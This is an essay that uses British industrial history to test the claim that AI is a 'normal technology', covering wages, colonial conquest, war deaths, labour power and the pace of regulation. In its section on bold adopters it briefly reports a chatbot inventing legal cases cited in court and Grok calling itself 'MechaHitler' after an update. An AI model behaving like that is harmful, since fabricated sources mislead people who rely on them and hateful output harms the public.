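Britain's population grew by 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year over the next fifty years. Crafts reckons that the economy before industrialisation could support growth of just under 0.5% a year without a fall in real wages. By 1820 there were 35% more people than that limit allowed. In earlier times, each extra 1% of population had cut real wages by about 0.7%, which would have meant a fall of about 25%. Real wages rose by 11.6% instead. By this calculation, real wages in 1820 were almost 50% higher than they would have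 been under the old pattern, which is why Crafts calls slow wage growth a good outcome.

Population growth also plays a large role in Allen's model. When he reran the model without it, the pause almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many new workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, and wages rose anyway.

Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made things worse by raising food prices at the start of the century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept prices high until 1846. Allen treats these factors as incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. That shows that the pause could have happened in peacetime, but not that the wars did no damage. For a family that could not afford bread in 1812, the war was at least as much a cause of hardship as the mechanisation of spinning.

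An opinion piece in UnHerd points out that living standards fell in most of continental Europe as its population boomed, while in Britain they hardly improved but did not collapse. Defenders of industrialisation also cite Ireland, where industry was scarce outside the north-east and about a million people died in the famine of the 1840s. Ireland is an imperfect comparison because it depended on the potato and was governed from London, but a Britain with twice as many people and no new industry would probably have been very poor.

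This is a good defence of industrialisation on average, but not of what happened to the weavers, or to the farm labourers who lost their winter earnings to threshing machines and rioted in the early 1830s. New jobs did appear, and lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, but not many of those jobs can have gone to ageing weavers. Their grandchildren did far better, because real wages rose by 123% after 1840.

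Later technologies caused less suffering. Clean water and sewers protected people's health without destroying a large trade. Electrification destroyed some jobs, but many of the people affected found others. For example, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American telephone operators, most of them young women, whom AT&T replaced with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. Later groups of young women found work as typists or waitresses, and their employment did not fall. Even in this fairly gentle transition, the women who already worked as operators did worse. Ten years later, they were less likely to have a job, and those who had one often earned less.

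### AI and young workers

The first possible signs of trouble from AI have appeared among people at the start of their careers. Tawil cites a November 2025 study by Stanford researchers, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in relative terms. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, employment had not changed among older workers or in occupations not exposed to AI.

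Other researchers dispute AI's impact on the labour market, and Tawil calls this "an area of active debate". It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that AI is already making it harder for some young people to start a career. Stanford's 16% figure measures a gap between groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

The study can't show whether the young people who miss out will soon find other work, as the young women of the 1920s did, or will still be earning less at 40. It also covers only about three years, and three years after weavers' pay peaked, nobody could have known the decline would last until 1850.

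The weavers' history also suggests that researchers should watch pay as closely as employment. Tawil writes that wages and employment in weaving both fell sharply once the mechanised loom spread, but wages fell long before employment did. There were more handloom weavers in 1820 than in 1806, so anyone who only counted them would have thought the trade was thriving. If total employment holds up as AI spreads, that will be good news about layoffs, but it won't rule out a similar decline, in which people keep their jobs but no longer earn enough to live on.

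## How did industrialisation change war and the balance of power?

The mills that ruined Lancashire's handloom weavers also took work from spinners and weavers in India, and British engineers built the steamers that helped to force open China's ports. By 1914 European states and their offshoots controlled most of the world's land, and the war they began that year killed some nine or ten million soldiers. Critics of the word "normal" could cite all this along with the misery of the mill towns, though how much of it can fairly be blamed on industry varies widely.

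### Shares of world manufacturing

The economic historian Paul Bairoch published the best-known estimates of where the world's goods came from in 1982. He tried to count cloth that families made by hand as well as the output of factories. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives the shares, in percent:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
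| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India (with Pakistan) | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

China and India had such large shares in 1750 mainly because they had so many people. Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing per head, reprinted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, use a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. In 1750 Britain stood at 10, China at 8 and India at 7. By 1900 China had fallen to 3 and India to 1.

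By Bairoch's estimates, China's share of world manufacturing shrank mostly because other countries produced more. China's total output was about a fifth lower in 1900 than in 1750, while world output more than quadrupled. India's output collapsed, falling by about 70% over the same period.

All these figures are rough, since nobody in 1750 was recording how much cloth Chinese villagers wove, but the direction of change is much more reliable than any single number. Even estimates for later years vary. Bairoch's figures imply that Britain's share in 1870 was a little over 20%, while a different series, in the Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*, puts it at 31.8%.

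The cause is also less obvious than the table suggests. India's share was already falling before 1800, when British factories had hardly begun to sell there. Clingingsmith and Williamson (2005), in *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain’s Industrial Ascent*, blame the early losses mainly on the break-up of the Mughal empire and on worsening drought. Drought struck in about one year in ten around 1735 and two years in five by 1813. As grain became expensive, wages had to rise so that workers could eat, and Indian cloth lost its price advantage abroad. They rely on prices partly because, as they admit, direct evidence for this period is scant.

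After about 1810, British factories and cheaper shipping caused most of the decline in Indian industry. In one part of Bihar, in eastern India, the share of people who lived from industry fell from over 21% around 1810 to under 9% in 1901. Most of the lost work was hand spinning, which women did at home in the afternoons. Indian families benefited from cheaper cloth, but India's British rulers kept the market open to Lancashire and gave local industry almost no tariff protection. An Indian government might have imposed high tariffs, as the United States did while it was building up its own factories.

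### How industry made conquest cheap

Manufacturing output is a poor guide to military strength. In 1860 China and Britain each made about a fifth of the world's manufactured goods. That October, British and French troops looted the emperor's Summer Palace outside Beijing, and the British then burned it. China's village workshops produced goods such as silk and pottery, which were of little use to the Qing dynasty against modern artillery.

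The historian Daniel Headrick offers an explanation in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). He argues that a few products of nineteenth-century industry and science made distant conquests cheap enough to be worth attempting. Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Four of the tools did much of the work:

- Steam gunboats could carry heavy guns up a river against the wind and current, which put inland cities within reach.
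- Quinine, a drug from the bark of the cinchona tree, protected Europeans against malaria. Fever killed roughly a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger in 1841. In 1854 another crew took quinine every day on the same river and nobody died.
- Breech-loading rifles, which a soldier loads from the rear of the barrel, fired several times faster than muskets, and he could reload them lying down.
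- Telegraph cables cut the time it took to send a message from London to India from months to hours, so governments could move troops quickly between colonies.

The First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, is the classic example of gunboats in war. British merchants were smuggling Indian opium into China, and in 1839 the Qing official Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it. Britain responded by sending a fleet. Its large sailing warships could smash coastal forts but were hard to manoeuvre in shallow rivers. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer belonging to the East India Company, needed only about six feet of water and carried two heavy guns on pivots. It towed sailing ships into positions they could not have reached on their own, and in January 1841 one of its rockets blew up a Chinese war junk near Canton.

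In the summer of 1842, steamers towed the British fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river. The canal carried much of Beijing's grain. With the canal blocked and Nanjing under threat, the Qing government ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. Fighting killed at most a few hundred people on the British side, and disease killed many more. Thousands of Chinese died.

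This is good evidence that steamers were important, but the other tools on the list played little part. British and Indian soldiers carried muzzle-loading muskets, many of which would not fire in the rain. Without a telegraph, the British envoy who reached a provisional agreement in January 1841 did not learn until the summer that London had rejected it and dismissed him. Britain might still have won the war with sailing ships and muskets, but more slowly.

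Europeans had also made large conquests without industry. In 1757, twelve years before Watt patented his steam engine, the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with the help of a conspiracy among his commanders. A people who could buy modern weapons could sometimes stop an industrial army. In 1896 Ethiopian soldiers with imported rifles destroyed an Italian force at Adwa. Two years later a Sudanese army without comparable weapons attacked British and Egyptian troops at Omdurman. More than 10,000 Sudanese died, compared with about 50 on the other side.

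Headrick's claim is consistent with these cases, because he was explaining why conquest became cheaper, and governments still had to want it. But he gives critics of the word "normal" one of their best examples. The steam engine was an ordinary general-purpose technology that people controlled throughout, and a temporary lead in using it allowed one country to dictate terms to another with many times its population.

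### Jeffrey Ding on diffusion

Industrial states also overtook one another. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that diffusion matters more than invention, and that the country that rises is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. This takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. The usual explanation is instead that a country rises by inventing a major new industry, such as cotton-spinning or chemicals, and earning large profits from it before anyone else catches up.

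Ding tests this on three periods. During the first industrial revolution, France had scientists as good as Britain's, but Britain had far more mechanics who could build, fit and repair iron machinery. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity, largely by using machine tools and standard parts to make goods such as sewing machines and bicycles. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but American firms used computers across more of the economy, and the United States stayed ahead.

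This fits Crafts's finding that steam added little to British growth until it had spread well beyond the mines and cotton mills. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to depend more on adoption than on who has the best model.

Ding has only three cases and is careful about what they explain. In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that the book does not claim to fully explain why Britain became a great power. It covers only how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, made Britain the economic leader. Economic leadership also does not guarantee victory in war. In Bairoch's figures for 1900, Russia made 8.8% of the world's manufactures and Japan 2.4%, yet Japan had defeated Russia by 1905.

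The Opium War also suggests that a country can use an early lead to do great damage before diffusion erodes it. Ding's theory concerns which country ends up richest after several decades, but the Qing government surrendered less than two years after the *Nemesis* arrived. An early lead in AI could be large. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, note that the United States and China hold over 80% of the world's AI supercomputing performance. They expect countries' institutions to diverge most if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated, and much less if it improves slowly and spreads fast. They are writing about regulation and public administration, but the same conditions would matter for military power.

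### Railways, shells and nitrogen

Industry let states move and supply enormous armies for years. States could already raise such armies before they had railways. Revolutionary France introduced mass conscription in 1793, and Napoleon led roughly half a million men into Russia in 1812. But he could not feed them, and hunger, disease and cold killed far more of them than the Russians did.

In 1870 Prussia and its German allies sent about 460,000 soldiers to the French frontier by rail in 18 days. In August 1914 Germany moved around three million in about two weeks, using some 11,000 trains. But once they left the trains, the soldiers still walked and horses pulled most of their supplies. An attacking army therefore moved further from its railways as it advanced, while the defenders' reinforcements arrived by train. This was one reason the Western Front hardly moved for most of four years.

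Mass production kept the guns supplied with shells. British factories made about half a million shells in 1914 and tens of millions a year by 1916. In the week before the infantry attacked on the Somme, British guns fired about 1.5 million shells. Shell production took hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them women, so a country's factory workforce became almost as important to its army as the soldiers.

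Explosives also needed nitrates, which Germany had imported from Chile until the British navy cut off the supply. German chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air using the Haber–Bosch process, and BASF had opened the first Haber–Bosch plant in 1913 to make fertiliser. During the war Germany turned the ammonia into nitric acid for explosives, without which it could hardly have fought until 1918. Chemical firms also supplied poison gas, which is better remembered but killed perhaps 90,000 soldiers, only about 1% of the military dead. The Haber–Bosch process therefore probably contributed far more to the killing than gas did.

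### Did industry make war deadlier?

The answer depends on the measure. The death tolls below are ranges historians commonly give, and include civilians who died of hunger and disease. The percentages are these tolls as a share of a rough estimate of world population at the time.

| War | Deaths | Share of world population | Share per year of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | 4–8 million | 0.7–1.5% | 0.02–0.05% |
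| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | 20–30 million | 1.6–2.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
| First World War, 1914–18 | 15–20 million | 0.8–1.1% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 60–80 million | 2.6–3.5% | 0.4–0.6% |

The First World War killed roughly two to five times as many people as the Thirty Years' War, but about the same share of the world's population. The German lands, where most of the Thirty Years' War was fought, lost an estimated 15% to a third of their people, a larger share than most countries lost in the First World War.

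The Taiping Rebellion is even harder to blame on industry. It was a civil war in China between the Qing dynasty and the followers of Hong Xiuquan, who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. It probably killed more people than the First World War, and a much larger share of the world's population. Both sides bought some Western guns and the Qing side used a few steamers, but most deaths came from famine and disease. Some historians argue that defeat in the Opium War weakened the Qing and helped cause the rebellion. But poverty, ethnic conflict and religion were also major causes, so it would be hard to justify attributing most of the deaths to British industry.

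The last column is the strongest evidence for the critics. In an average year, the First World War, fought between industrial states, killed a share of humanity at least four times as large as the Thirty Years' War did. But industry and science also saved some soldiers. Disease caused about three-quarters of British deaths in the Crimean War of the 1850s. On the Western Front, with better sanitation and vaccines, weapons killed many more British soldiers than disease did.

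In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that a person's risk of dying violently has fallen over the centuries. He prefers shares of population to absolute numbers, so he compares atrocities from different eras by scaling each death toll up to the world population of the mid-twentieth century. On his list, the Second World War comes ninth and the First World War sixteenth, three places below the Thirty Years' War. The An Lushan revolt in eighth-century China comes first, with 36 million deaths scaled up to 429 million. That figure relies on a drop in the Chinese census count, but the real toll was probably far lower, because the government had lost control of much of its territory and could not count everyone who lived there.

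In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputes Pinker's conclusions about war. He objects to dividing war deaths by world population, because a war between France and Germany does not become milder when more children are born in Brazil. When he compared battle deaths with the populations of the warring countries, he found no downward trend in how deadly wars had been since 1815. He also found no long decline, before the end of the Cold War, in how often states used force against each other.

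Part of this dispute is about how much anyone can learn from a few quiet decades. The sizes of wars vary so much that a handful of them account for most of the deaths. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, studied 95 wars between states in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He found that among larger wars, the chance of one killing more than *x* soldiers falls roughly in proportion to

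*x*^(−0.53)

A war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare (10^0.53 ≈ 3.4). If that pattern holds, we should expect long gaps between very large wars even when the underlying risk of war hasn't changed. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently call it a trend.

Braumoeller's results fit poorly with Pinker's argument, but they don't support the view that industry made war deadlier either. During the period he studied, armies went from muskets to machine guns and then to bombers. If the typical war did not become more lethal for the countries fighting it, better weapons alone can't have had the effect many people assume. But his figures leave out most civilian deaths, and because they start in 1815, they can't show whether industrial wars were worse than earlier ones.

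Industrialised war killed more people, and killed them faster, but whether industry raised the average person's risk of dying in war is unproven. The faster pace gave governments and populations less time to back out of a catastrophe once it had started.

### Power within countries

In industrial countries, machinery at first strengthened its owners. A mill owner could dismiss a troublesome worker, who might lose a company house along with the job. But factories and mines brought workers together, which made them much easier to organise than weavers scattered among cottages. British trade unions had about 750,000 members in 1888 and four million by 1913.

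Workers could also stop an industrial economy. In 1912 about a million British coal miners went on strike, which threatened the railways, the factories and the heating of most homes. Within weeks Parliament passed a minimum wage law for the mines. Handloom weavers had petitioned for a minimum wage a century earlier and got nothing, because by then the country could manage without any particular weaver.

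Governments gained power too. In April 1848 the Chartists, who campaigned for votes for working men, called a mass meeting in London. The government took over the telegraph network for its own use and could bring troops to the capital by rail. The meeting ended peacefully and Parliament rejected the Chartists' petition, as it had rejected two earlier ones.

Almost all of the Chartists' demands later became law. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that fear of revolution was the reason. During unrest, the rich can promise the poor a larger share of the country's income, but they have little reason to keep the promise once the unrest ends. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then defend their share. On this account, industry helped to widen the franchise by crowding workers into cities,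 where they were more of a threat.

The theory fits Britain in 1867, when Parliament gave the vote to many working men in the towns a year after a crowd tore down the railings of Hyde Park. It fits other places less well. Most American states had given the vote to nearly all white men by the 1850s, when the country was still largely agricultural, and New Zealand, a country of farmers, was the first to let women vote in national elections. Prussia had some of the most modern industry in Europe, but until 1918 it weighted votes by how much tax people paid. In the steel town of Essen, the industrialist Alfred Krupp at times paid so much tax that he chose a third of the town council by himself.

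War also helped extend the vote. Around 40% of British men could not vote in 1914. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all of them, and to most women over 30, in 1918, after Britain had needed millions of men and women as soldiers and munitions workers. For about a century, industry made governments and employers depend on large numbers of ordinary people, though it did not make democracy inevitable.

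Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power among the dangers of normal AI, and this history suggests one way it could arise. Machines took over much work in the nineteenth century, but industrial economies and their armies still needed miners, railwaymen and riflemen, who could refuse to cooperate. AI that replaced such people would weaken their bargaining position even if humans kept full control of the AI.

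### The missing military

The normal-technology essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says very little about war or the balance of power, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI. They define an arms race as companies, governments or armed forces deploying ever more powerful AI without adequate oversight, but then exclude the armed forces on the grounds that military AI involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need a deeper analysis.

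The remaining argument is about accidents with civilian AI. If a country lets its hospitals or power companies use unsafe systems, most of the harm falls on its own people, so its government has little reason to compete with other countries by lowering safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which countries did not race to build as they did nuclear weapons. The risk of accidents at home produced a public backlash that held the nuclear power industry back in many countries. They grant that a government in a great-power conflict might accept more accidents to win. In April 2025, they saw plenty of rivalry between the United States and China over building models, but no rush to adopt them carelessly.

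This is a good argument about accidents, but civilian and military technology are rarely so easy to separate. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Civilian industry, including the railways and BASF's fertiliser plant, also supplied most of what made the armies of 1914 so large and destructive.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project made a similar point in their July 2025 reply. They appreciated the honesty of the exclusion, but said nobody can dismiss the danger of an arms race without considering the armed forces, which are central to it. They also pointed out that the American military depends on civilian AI, because the most advanced American systems come from companies such as OpenAI and Google rather than arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin. So they expect military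 considerations to stop the government from controlling the civilian industry, even when control would otherwise be wise. They suspect that opponents of regulation largely mean military competition when they say America has to compete with China.

The Pentagon does depend on civilian AI companies. In the summer of 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, such deals did not come until late 2026. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The dispute went to court. A government was pressing a civilian company to accept fewer limits. That is hard to reconcile with a neat division between civilian AI, which governments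 regulate for safety, and military AI, which can be left for separate analysis later.

Armed forces already use AI to find targets and guide weapons. American commanders said image-recognition software helped them choose targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and some drones now carry software that can steer them through the last part of an attack after they lose the link.

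The jammed drone is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will stay in control. They expect market forces to favour human control, because a company loses money when its AI makes mistakes. On a battlefield full of jammers, a drone that has to wait for a human decision misses its target, so an army has a strong reason to let the software decide.

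## Does gradual spread give societies time to adapt?

An army that loses drones to jamming will change its software as fast as it can, but hospitals, schools and insurers move much more slowly. Their slowness is the best reason to find the word "normal" reassuring. If AI takes decades to spread through the economy, that gives people time to get used to it and governments time to write the rules.

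The normal-technology essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute bases this case on a loop in which developers learn from how people use a product and then build a better one. With electricity, computers and the internet, this loop took several decades. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to affect different industries at different times, which would let workers shift towards tasks that machines can't yet do. Caution slows the process further where mistakes are serious. In earlier work, they collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

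The essay describes gradual progress as "allowing people and institutions to adapt". This means they have the opportunity to adapt, and the history of industrialization is the best evidence of whether they take it.

### Why electric factories took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the economist Paul David's account of electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in Manhattan in the early 1880s, but electricity made little visible difference to American productivity for nearly 40 years. In 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

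In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn sections of the old shafts, an arrangement called group drive, and saved little money. The large gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, alter one department without stopping the rest, and use a light, single-storey building, because the walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. But these changes required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had little reason to replace it.

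David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity in American manufacturing surged when owners rebuilt their factories to use electricity. For about three decades, output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. David and Wright attribute the surge partly to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more out of each worker. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer attribute less of the growth to electricity than David and Wright do.

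This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how long electricity took to change factories, but the change came quickly once it began. A technology that takes 50 years to spread may still have much of its effect within ten. A manufacturer in 1915 could reasonably have thought that electricity was a modest improvement on steam, but within 15 years most of his competitors had reorganised their factories.

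David was also explaining a delay in benefits. Owners had to redesign the whole factory to get full value from electric motors. Harm can begin with a technology's first few users, long before its effects show up in national statistics. An early cotton mill, for example, needed no such redesign before a child could be injured in it.

### Three harms and the laws that followed

Cotton mills, industrial towns and steamboats all spread over decades, so they are a fair test of whether slow change lets governments act in time.

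| Harm | Evident by | First national law | First law with real force | Years from harm to forceful law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in British mills | 1784 | 1802 | 1833 | 49 |
| Disease in English towns | 1832 | 1848 | 1875 | 43 |
| Exploding boilers on American steamboats | 1816 | 1838 | 1852 | 36 |

The starting dates are matters of judgement. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle cites a conservative estimate that by about 1784 a third of the workers in country mills were pauper apprentices, unpaid children whom mill owners took from workhouses and orphanages. In 1784, doctors investigating a fever at a mill near Manchester warned that long hours were harming the children there. Dating the disease problem from the cholera epidemic of 1831–32 makes the government's delay look shorter, because towns had been deadly for centuries before then.

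Parliament began to regulate the mills fairly early but at first appointed nobody to check that owners complied. The 1802 Act limited apprentices to 12 hours' work a day, and an 1819 Act banned children under nine from cotton mills. Both relied on local magistrates for enforcement, according to The Peel Web's *Factory Legislation 1802-1878*. The 1833 Act limited children aged 9 to 13 to 48 hours' work a week and created inspectors who could impose penalties. Only four inspectors covered about 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded the law at first, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*.

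Even 1833 may be too early a date for success. The inspectors' reports show the number of children under 13 in textile mills falling from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) casts doubt on that fall. The study searched the 1851 census for each child listed in the age certificates and school registers of two large cotton businesses, and found that the census had missed about a third of them. After correcting the census for cotton alone, it estimates that textile mills still employed 58,000 children under 13 in 1851. At one of the two businesses, the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, children's share of the workforce rose from 18% in 1838 to 22% in 1841, then fell to under 12% by 1844. The number of children there held steady from 1845 until about 1860.

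Two large firms can't represent the whole industry, especially since large firms could best afford the schools that the law required. The Acts also shortened children's working day well before they got children out of the mills, which a headcount doesn't show. From 1844, children under 13 could normally work only six and a half hours a day and had to spend three hours in school.

Parliament let the government impose health reform on towns that had not asked for it only after years of high death rates. Under the Public Health Act of 1848, a district got a local board of health if a tenth of its taxpayers petitioned for one. Otherwise, the government could impose a board only where deaths had averaged more than 23 per 1,000 people a year for seven years (Fee and Brown, *The Public Health Act of 1848*). Most of the measures were voluntary. Those that became compulsory in 1875 included clean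 water for every household, covered sewers and a medical officer in each area, according to Newcastle University's *Public Health Reforms*.

The death rate hardly changed between 1866, when it was 23.4 per 1,000, and 1875, when it was 22.7, according to Clemson University's *Industrial Revolution (1800’s-1940’s)*. The early boards may still have helped, because people kept moving from the countryside into more dangerous towns, which would have pushed the rate up. London built its great sewers before the 1875 Act required them, but only after the hot summer of 1858, when the stench of the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament.

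### The steamboats

The steamboat is the most instructive case because the remedy was available almost from the start. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat killed several of the crew of the *Washington* in 1816. A year later, a panel advising Philadelphia's city council recommended regular boiler tests and two safety valves on every boat, one of them locked so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. The state legislature ignored this advice, as Invention & Technology recounts in *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress didn't require boiler tests and a locked valve until 1852.

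In the meantime Congress mostly responded to disasters. An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, and the Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers and disproved several popular theories, including one that the water turned into explosive hydrogen. They recommended inspections in 1836, but Congress did not act until after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people.

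The law Congress passed that year was badly designed. Inspectors had no standards to apply, and their only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. The 1852 law created a federal inspection service, required an annual test of each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure, and made engineers get licences.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested both laws against records of explosions and traffic on the western rivers. They found that the 1852 law had a measurable effect but the 1838 law did not. Their figures imply that about 130 explosions would have occurred between 1853 and 1860 if earlier trends had continued, but there were fewer than 50. Other changes at the time may explain part of the drop.

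They also found that steamboats had been getting safer per mile from the beginning, without help from Congress. One reason was the doctor pump, which kept water flowing to the boilers when the boat stopped. Older pumps ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat did, so most explosions happened at or near docks. In this case people did adapt as the technology spread, by trial and error and for their own reasons.

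But traffic grew faster than safety improved. These totals come from multiplying the rates that Langlois and colleagues report by the distance that passengers and crew travelled:

| Western rivers | 1825–29 | 1848–52 | 1853–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles travelled per year, all people (millions) | 90 | 1,700 | 2,590 |
| Explosions per billion miles | 38 | 8 | 2 |
| Deaths from explosions per year | 18 | 180 | 72 |

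Between the late 1820s and around 1850, steamboat explosions per mile fell by almost 80%, but the number of people killed each year rose tenfold. A boat owner could have cited the lower rate to tell Congress, truthfully, that boats were safer than ever. It is good to regulate a technology in its early years, when few people use it and mistakes kill few of them, but for the same reason legislators feel little pressure to act then.

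In all three cases, governments adapted because of the damage, decades after someone had pointed it out. More time might not have helped, since Pennsylvania had good advice in 1817 and didn't follow it.

### Do the boldest users set the pace?

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that societies will have decades to adapt. They expect the most aggressive users to set the pace of adoption, and they dismiss the 50 prediction tools as outdated examples from the 2010s, when an institution had to buy and install such software. A lawyer can now consult a chatbot without asking anyone, and the public finds out only when a court filing cites a case that doesn't exist. In July 2025, after an update that they call untested, Grok spent hours calling itself "MechaHitler". It went offline briefly, and millions of people continued to ask it factual questions afterward.

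Alexander and his colleagues think the most important of these users are the AI companies, which face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use their own models. A company with superintelligence could also use it to persuade officials to remove bureaucratic obstacles. On this view, slow adoption elsewhere, such as a government archive still using paper in 2040, hardly matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company deploys a feature by making it available, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about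 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is far below the AI Futures Project's figure of 76% for clinical decisions, but the two surveys probably counted different things.

The figure for thinking models is weaker evidence than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in the same guide that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Use had been low partly because few people opened the menu for choosing a model, not just because habits change slowly, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one product release. Redesigning a hospital's procedures is much harder, but some barriers to diffusion are evidently this easy to remove.

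Software is a good place to test the dispute, because programmers took up AI early and have no factories to rebuild. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. In another 2026 study, which MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

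A determined employer can get twice as much code quite quickly, but most of the extra activity never reaches users. Someone still has to decide what is worth building, check that it works and persuade people to want it. If so much of the gain is lost in software, hospitals and courts seem unlikely to change faster. On this point, the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor.

Gradual spread doesn't settle whether societies will have time to adapt, because AI companies can benefit from code that improves their own models without waiting for others to adopt the technology. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the boldest adopters are getting much more out of AI than the average firm. The wider economy could therefore change slowly while AI companies speed up.

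Industrial history also gives Alexander's argument some support that he doesn't cite. The mills of 1784 employed a tiny share of British workers, so average diffusion was very low. But the mills' apprentices worked for the most aggressive adopters, so slow change elsewhere didn't protect them. Average diffusion is a good guide to when AI will transform the economy, but AI could start hurting people before then.

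### Richer states, shorter notice

Modern governments should do better than Parliament did in 1833 or Congress in 1838. The steamboat law was the first federal safety regulation in the United States, so Congress had no agency to copy and little experience. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI is entering a world that is already highly regulated. A doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot can face a malpractice suit under laws that existed long before chatbots, and the US Food and Drug Administration already supervises medical devices. Workers can also vote now, unlike most mill hands in 1833.

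Governments can now act very fast in favourable conditions. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated trading seems to have played a part. About five weeks later, regulators approved new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. A regulator with the necessary powers already existed, the exchanges could halt trading electronically, and the people who lost money were investors with influence, but even with these advantages the new rule came only after the crash.

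Wealth and experience don't guarantee a quick response, either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Such institutions slow the spread of AI, but they may be just as slow to protect people from its harms.

AI may also leave governments less time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier technologies gave people more time to adjust. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to get cheaper, then put up with slow connections and few websites, so they learned to use it gradually. A new AI feature reaches everyone on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor think this immediate access has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use something new.

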